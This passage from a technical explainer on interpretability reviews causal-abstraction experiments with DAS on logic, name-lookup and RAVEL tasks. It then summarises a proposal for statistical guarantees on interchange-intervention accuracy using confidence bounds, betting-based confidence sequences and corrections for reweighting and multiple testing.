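The researchers added D and repeated the procedure. DAS found a near-perfect unit for D at a later token and a partial one at an earlier token in layer 5. Sorting the inputs by the results of swapping the partial unit separated them according to A. The researchers had recovered the formula's structure starting from the answer alone. They conclude that the model does not use "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer as the original formula. The near-perfect unit for D supports this, but aligning the alternative formula's steps, "A or C" and "B or C", would compare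 the two more directly.

The second experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there. Swapping the whole hidden state at the last token in layer 15 gave the predicted output in both directions for only 24% of the pairs. The main bucket consisted largely of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Inputs selected by a rule based on those four positions had an IIA of 90%, and inputs selected by a classifier that used SAE features had an IIA of 98%. Earlier research had already found by hand that the position hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, so this experiment is a good check on the method.

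The third experiment, in which the researchers trained DAS for isolation on RAVEL's language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, is harder to interpret. The unit had an IIA of only 14.3%, but IIA was about 98% within each of two buckets, one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities. The researchers conclude that the training achieved some isolation only by reducing the language variable to a few coarse clusters. But two cities in the same bucket usually share a language, so the algorithm predicts no change, and a unit with no effect would also score well. The high scores within these buckets are therefore weak evidence that the unit represents English or Spanish. In the logic task, this objection applies only to the bucket where D is True, because C still varies in the other bucket and changes the answer.

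### Statistical guarantees for an accuracy

An IIA from a sample is an estimate, and papers often report it without an error margin. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes stating exactly which inputs and interventions the score is an average over, and then attaching a guarantee to it. If a researcher draws $n$ independent tests and fixes $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured score is within

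$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average. With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 3.0 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 78% means a true value between about 75% and 81%. Independence matters here. The 512 prompts in the Gemma experiment form 261,632 ordered pairs, but each prompt appears in 1,022 of them, so the formula would give far too narrow a range if we used the number of pairs as $n$.

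The guarantee also fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it seems good enough. To allow for this, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that hold at all sample sizes at once. The simplest version widens the margin at 2,000 tests from 3.0 to 7.0 points.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each candidate value $m$ of the true failure rate, it starts with a capital of 1 and updates it after every test:

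$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big)$$

$B_t$ is 1 if test $t$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and $\lambda_t$ is a bet that depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true rate, the capital is unlikely ever to reach $1/\delta$, which is 20 at 95% confidence, so we can rule out $m$ if it does. For a candidate failure rate of 10% and the largest bet that Asiaee allows, $\lambda = -0.5$, each success multiplies the capital by 1.05. The capital passes 20 after 62 successes in a row, which rules out that rate.

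Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each abstraction was a smaller network that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one hidden layer, or merged them into 256. Each test swapped every remaining unit with some fixed probability and compared the two networks' answers. The table shows how often they agreed:

| Smaller network | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 | With probability 0.1 |
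|---|---|---|
| Keeps the neurons that vary most | 69% | 99% |
| Merges neurons | 56% | 98% |
| Keeps random neurons | 52% | 95% |

With the milder swaps, the betting method needed 64 tests to certify that the first network agrees at least 90% of the time, and the simpler method needed 1,141. With the stronger swaps, none of the abstractions could be certified at that level. The same smaller network can be excellent or poor depending on how much of the state each test replaces, so an accuracy figure means little unless the researcher also reports the distribution of swaps.

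Asiaee's method also lets a researcher look for failures deliberately. Suppose one type of swap makes up 10% of the intended tests and fails half the time, while all other swaps succeed. The true failure rate is 5%. If the researcher makes that type 40% of the tests, the raw failure rate rises to 20%. Multiplying each failure by 0.1/0.4, the ratio of the intended to the actual frequency, brings the estimate back to 5%.

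Choosing the best of many units requires another correction. If a researcher tests DAS at 32 layers and reports the highest score, they can simply divide $\delta$ by 32. For a fixed sample of 2,000 tests per layer, this widens the margin from 3.0 to 4.2 points.

Asiaee stresses that certification is about estimating a score, not about whether the abstraction captures the network's causal structure. The wrong algorithm for the majority vote would easily be certified as 99% accurate if the tests swapped one variable at a time.
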